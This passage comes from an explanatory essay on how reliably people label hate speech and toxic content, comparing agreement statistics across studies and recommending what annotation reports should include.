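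The definition did affect the answers. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Their answers on whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned were almost always the same. They seem to have accepted Twitter's view that hate speech should be banned, without agreeing any better on which tweets were hate speech. Ross and colleagues, who knew the research literature, had an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets themselves.

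Later projects report higher values. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.56 for six students trained over three rounds to label texts as toxic or not. It also lists earlier values for HateXplain, Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues recruited 18 people from organisations that work on hate speech and online safety. Three of them judged whether each of 1,600 texts in English, French or Greek contained hate speech, answering "yes", "unsure" or "no".

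| Labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, internet users | 0.18–0.29 |
| Ross and colleagues, the researchers themselves | 0.38 |
| HateXplain (2021) | 0.46 |
| Social Bias Frames (2020) | 0.51 |
| Liartis and colleagues, English | 0.54 |
| Atil and colleagues | 0.56 |
| ToxiGen (2022) | 0.64 |
| Liartis and colleagues, Greek | 0.65 |
| Liartis and colleagues, French | 0.74 |

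None of these values reaches 0.80, and only the French one is above 0.667. Anyone who applied Krippendorff's standard strictly would have to reject nearly all of them.

The later values are higher, but this doesn't mean that people agree more about hate speech than they did in 2017. The students and the online-safety workers had training or relevant experience, unlike Ross and colleagues' participants. Liartis and colleagues also counted "unsure" as halfway between "yes" and "no", which reduced the penalty for some disagreements. Their French and English texts came from different collections, which may explain why 29% of the English texts received both a "yes" and a "no", compared with 10% of the French ones.

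The students in Atil and colleagues' study also chose which social group each text was about, from 24 options including "no target". Alpha for this was 0.66, higher than for the yes/no question about toxicity. A long list of labels can be at least as reliable as a short one if its labels are more concrete. It is usually easier to see that a text is about refugees than to decide whether it is toxic.

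### Whether low agreement makes labels unusable

In content analysis, low agreement is a reason not to use the labels. If annotators can't reproduce each other's labels, some labels are wrong or the categories don't fit the material, and any finding may depend on who did the labelling. Ross and colleagues accept much of this argument and conclude that hate speech is too vague a concept to label reliably without much better definitions and guidelines.

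The main objection comes from machine learning. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008) in which agreement poorly predicted how well a model learned from the labels. Given enough examples, a model can still find the underlying pattern when annotators make random mistakes. But if they all repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, such as flagging every comment that contains a slur, the model learns it, even though agreement may be high.

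Artstein and Poesio reply that learning a pattern doesn't make it meaningful. Researchers still need evidence that the labels capture something other people would recognise. This is a good reply, but it supports checking what annotators disagree about more than rejecting every dataset below 0.80.

Other researchers consider low agreement normal for this kind of material. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that several points of view may be equally valid, and that combining them into one label can erase minority perspectives. If people from a targeted group find a joke threatening and others don't, guidelines that require everyone to label it "harmless" would raise kappa but hide the targeted group's reaction, which is what a researcher most needs to know.

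Careless work also lowers agreement. Someone with a badly labelled dataset could present random clicks as differences in perspective, and a low alpha would be consistent with that claim. To show that people truly differ, a researcher needs evidence that each annotator would give the same answers again.

### When annotators disagree with themselves

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, collected this evidence for hate speech. Bilingual crowd workers labelled 96 texts, half in English and half in German, as hateful or not, then labelled them again at least two weeks later. The analysis covers the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed all the attention checks.

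On average, annotators gave the same answer in both rounds for only 74.5% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.49. Two different annotators agreed on 64.2%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.28. The most consistent annotator repeated 91.6% of their answers and the least consistent only 20%. Half of the texts appeared in a different language in the second round, but annotators were slightly more consistent on those than on the others.

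Two people gave different answers on 35.8% of the texts, and the same person, asked again, changed their answer on 25.5%. If people differed only because everyone's answers fluctuate, the two figures would be about the same. By this rough estimate, about 10 of the 36 percentage points of disagreement come from lasting differences of opinion, and the other 26 from answers that the same person might not repeat.

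Even a careful annotator may change a label on a second reading, because the text is close to their threshold for calling language hateful or is ambiguous enough to read differently on another day. Still, a label that the annotator would reverse two weeks later is weak evidence of a perspective that a dataset should preserve.

The instructions were deliberately minimal, which probably made the answers less stable. Abercrombie and colleagues mention another project in which experts labelled abusive language under closer supervision and agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89.

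*Consistency is Key* proposes sorting items by how well people agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. If people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is more likely that the item is ambiguous or difficult, or that the labelling is poor. The idea is sensible, but the paper's own test didn't confirm it. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items twice for each of four tasks, including offensive language, and two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications were unrelated to the workers' agreement. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with scores from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so the test may have failed because they couldn't reliably tell subjective items from ambiguous ones.

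Repeat labelling can therefore show how much disagreement persists, but not yet why a particular comment causes it. Researchers rarely collect repeat labels. *Consistency is Key* found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported them.

### Comparing a dataset with a replication

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that a threshold of 0.6 is unreasonable for subjective questions answered by a varied crowd. They note that agreement about the toxicity of online discussions is typically between 0.2 and 0.4. Instead of a fixed cut-off, they propose having a second group label the same items. If that group reaches a similar kappa, the first group's low value probably reflects the difficulty of the task more than poor work.

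Two groups can have the same kappa and still agree on different things, so Wong and colleagues also calculate a cross-kappa, which measures agreement only between annotators from different groups. They divide it by the square root of the product of the two groups' own kappas. The result is about 1 if people agree with the other group as well as with their own.

They tested the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

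| Emotion | Groups compared | Kappa within each group | Cross-kappa | Cross-kappa after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Contentment is the most worrying case, because each city had a respectable kappa but knowing what people in one city saw would not have helped predict what people in the other saw. Nobody could have discovered this from a single group's kappa. Something similar may have happened with the hate-speech texts that Abercrombie and colleagues used. Two annotators originally labelled them with almost perfect agreement, but the kappa between those labels and the majority vote of 22 crowd workers was only 0.44.

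But the method can't show that labels are good enough to use. For awe, the two cities resembled each other fairly well after the division, but annotators within each city barely agreed. Two groups could also share a prejudice or misread the guidelines in the same way. Wong and colleagues suggest using a trusted group, such as experts, as the benchmark. For harm, people may disagree about whom to trust, and that choice could decide the result. The evidence also comes from judgements of faces, so the same pattern may not hold for offensive comments.

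Replication is still the best of these approaches for finding out whether a low agreement value is typical of a task, but it is less useful for deciding whether a typical value is acceptable.

### Averaging several annotators

Many projects collect several ratings for each item and use the average. As Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out, researchers usually report only how well individuals agree, which understates how reproducible the average is. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the difference. If R is the reliability of one annotator and k is the number of annotators, then

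reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

We can think of R as the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between items, and 1 − R as the share that comes from individual annotators. Averaging the ratings of k annotators leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k. The items' share then becomes R / (R + (1 − R)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

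| Reliability of one annotator | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Wong and Paritosh tested this by collecting two new sets of 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.57, and averages of 13 had a reliability of 0.94. The formula gave almost the same value for the averages using only two ratings per pair.

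Ross and colleagues' results also fit the formula well. For each tweet, they calculated the share of participants in each group who called it hate speech, and the two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895. For groups of 25 and 31 people with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29, the formula implies a correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 if both groups were judging the same thing. The comparison is rough because it covers only twenty tweets, but it suggests that a group can produce a fairly stable ranking even when its members barely agree with one another.

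The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable members of one population whose individual deviations are independent. Five friends who label comments together, or five copies of the same model, will share many errors that averaging won't remove. The formula also applies to averages of numbers. For a yes/no question, the average is the share of people who said yes, so a comment might score 0.6 rather than be labelled "offensive".

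Most labelling projects take a majority vote instead, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes. Abercrombie and colleagues' data show that the difference can matter. The formula gives about 0.90 for an average of 22 people whose individual kappa is 0.28. But when the same 22 people labelled the texts again, the kappa between their two majority votes was only 0.77. A few changed answers can reverse a close vote while hardly changing the average.

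Averaging can't settle a conflict of values either. By the formula, averages of ten people would have a reliability for contentment of 0.89 in Mexico City and 0.95 in Kuala Lumpur, but the two averages would still be unrelated. Likewise, if 60% of a population considers a joke hateful and 40% doesn't, a larger sample will make the estimate of that 60% more precise, but it won't settle whether a platform should remove the joke. Someone has to decide whose judgement counts, and high reliability can make that decision easy to overlook.

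### How much agreement different uses require

When one moderator decides what happens to a post, the benefit of averaging disappears, and the relevant reliability is that of a single annotator. About 48% of the texts that Atil and colleagues' students labelled were toxic, so an alpha of 0.56 means that two students would disagree on about 22% of the texts, and the outcome for those would depend on who read them. That much disagreement seems too high for permanently banning someone, whether the cause is carelessness or an honest difference of opinion. It may be acceptable for deciding which posts a second person should check.

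When harmful posts are rare, positive agreement is easier to interpret than any of these coefficients. If Ana's flags on the original 1,000 comments had led to removal, Ben would have left 60% of the removed comments online.

More disagreement is acceptable in training data, as long as it is close to random. A project with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting more labels per comment and labelling more comments. Neither choice helps much if annotators consistently misread a dialect or a type of joke. These errors don't show up in the agreement figure, so the trained model is worth testing on a separate set of carefully checked examples.

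Comparing models may require more reliable labels than training them does, because the differences between models are often small. Liartis and colleagues tested their detection system with two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a smaller Llama-based one, and scored both against several versions of the human labels. These versions differed in how they treated texts with any disagreement or "unsure" answer. The table gives the F-scores for Greek.

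| Treatment of disputed texts | Claude | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Follow the majority | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Count them as not hateful | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Count them as hateful | 0.84 | 0.80 |

In Greek, where alpha was 0.65, the Llama-based model scored higher under three of the treatments and lower under the fourth. We can't tell from the Greek labels which model is better, because the answer depends on how disputed texts are treated. In English, alpha was lower, at 0.54, but Claude was ahead by 5 to 11 points under every treatment, so the labels were good enough for that comparison. Rescoring the models under different treatments is therefore more informative than checking whether alpha exceeds a cut-off.

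### What to report

Published papers rarely give readers enough information to make these judgements. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. About half of those with human annotators reported any measure of agreement. Of the reported values, 52% came with no interpretation, and another 27% had only a loose description such as "high" or "fair". Some authors described values below 0.3 as "reasonable". Only 5% of the values came with a comparison to earlier studies. (Klie read and labelled all the papers alone, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own.)

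Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement values. This is a serious omission because many values come from small samples. When researchers measured agreement on only part of a dataset, the median sample was 200 items.

The usual large-sample formula gives the following 95% confidence intervals for Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.37 if their pattern of labels stays the same and only the number of comments changes.

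| Comments labelled by both | 95% confidence interval for kappa |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 to 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.19 to 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| 6,300 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With 200 comments, the interval runs from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 items, which they say gives a margin of about 0.05 when the expected agreement is 0.8. That is enough for a yes/no question with evenly split answers, but for flags as rare as Ana and Ben's, the same margin would require about 6,300 comments.

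Researchers can also calculate an interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of items from the original one with replacement, recalculate the coefficient, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Wong and colleagues found a kappa of 0.05 for "contemplation" in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, on the same videos with the same instructions, and an interval calculated from one city's labels would not have predicted the other city's kappa.

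A useful report of agreement on harm labels would include:

- who the annotators were, how they were trained, and whether they worked independently from written guidelines
- how many items and how many labels per item the figure is based on, and how the researchers chose those items
- a confidence interval for the coefficient, alongside percent agreement and the prevalence and agreement for each label
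- the reliability of the averaged rating as well as that of one annotator, if the dataset uses averages
- how often annotators repeated their own answers after two weeks or more, on at least a small sample

Researchers should set a target for agreement before labelling begins, based on a pilot or an earlier study of similar material, and explain why it suits the intended use. They should also publish each annotator's labels where privacy allows, so that others can calculate a different coefficient, merge labels or treat disputed comments differently.
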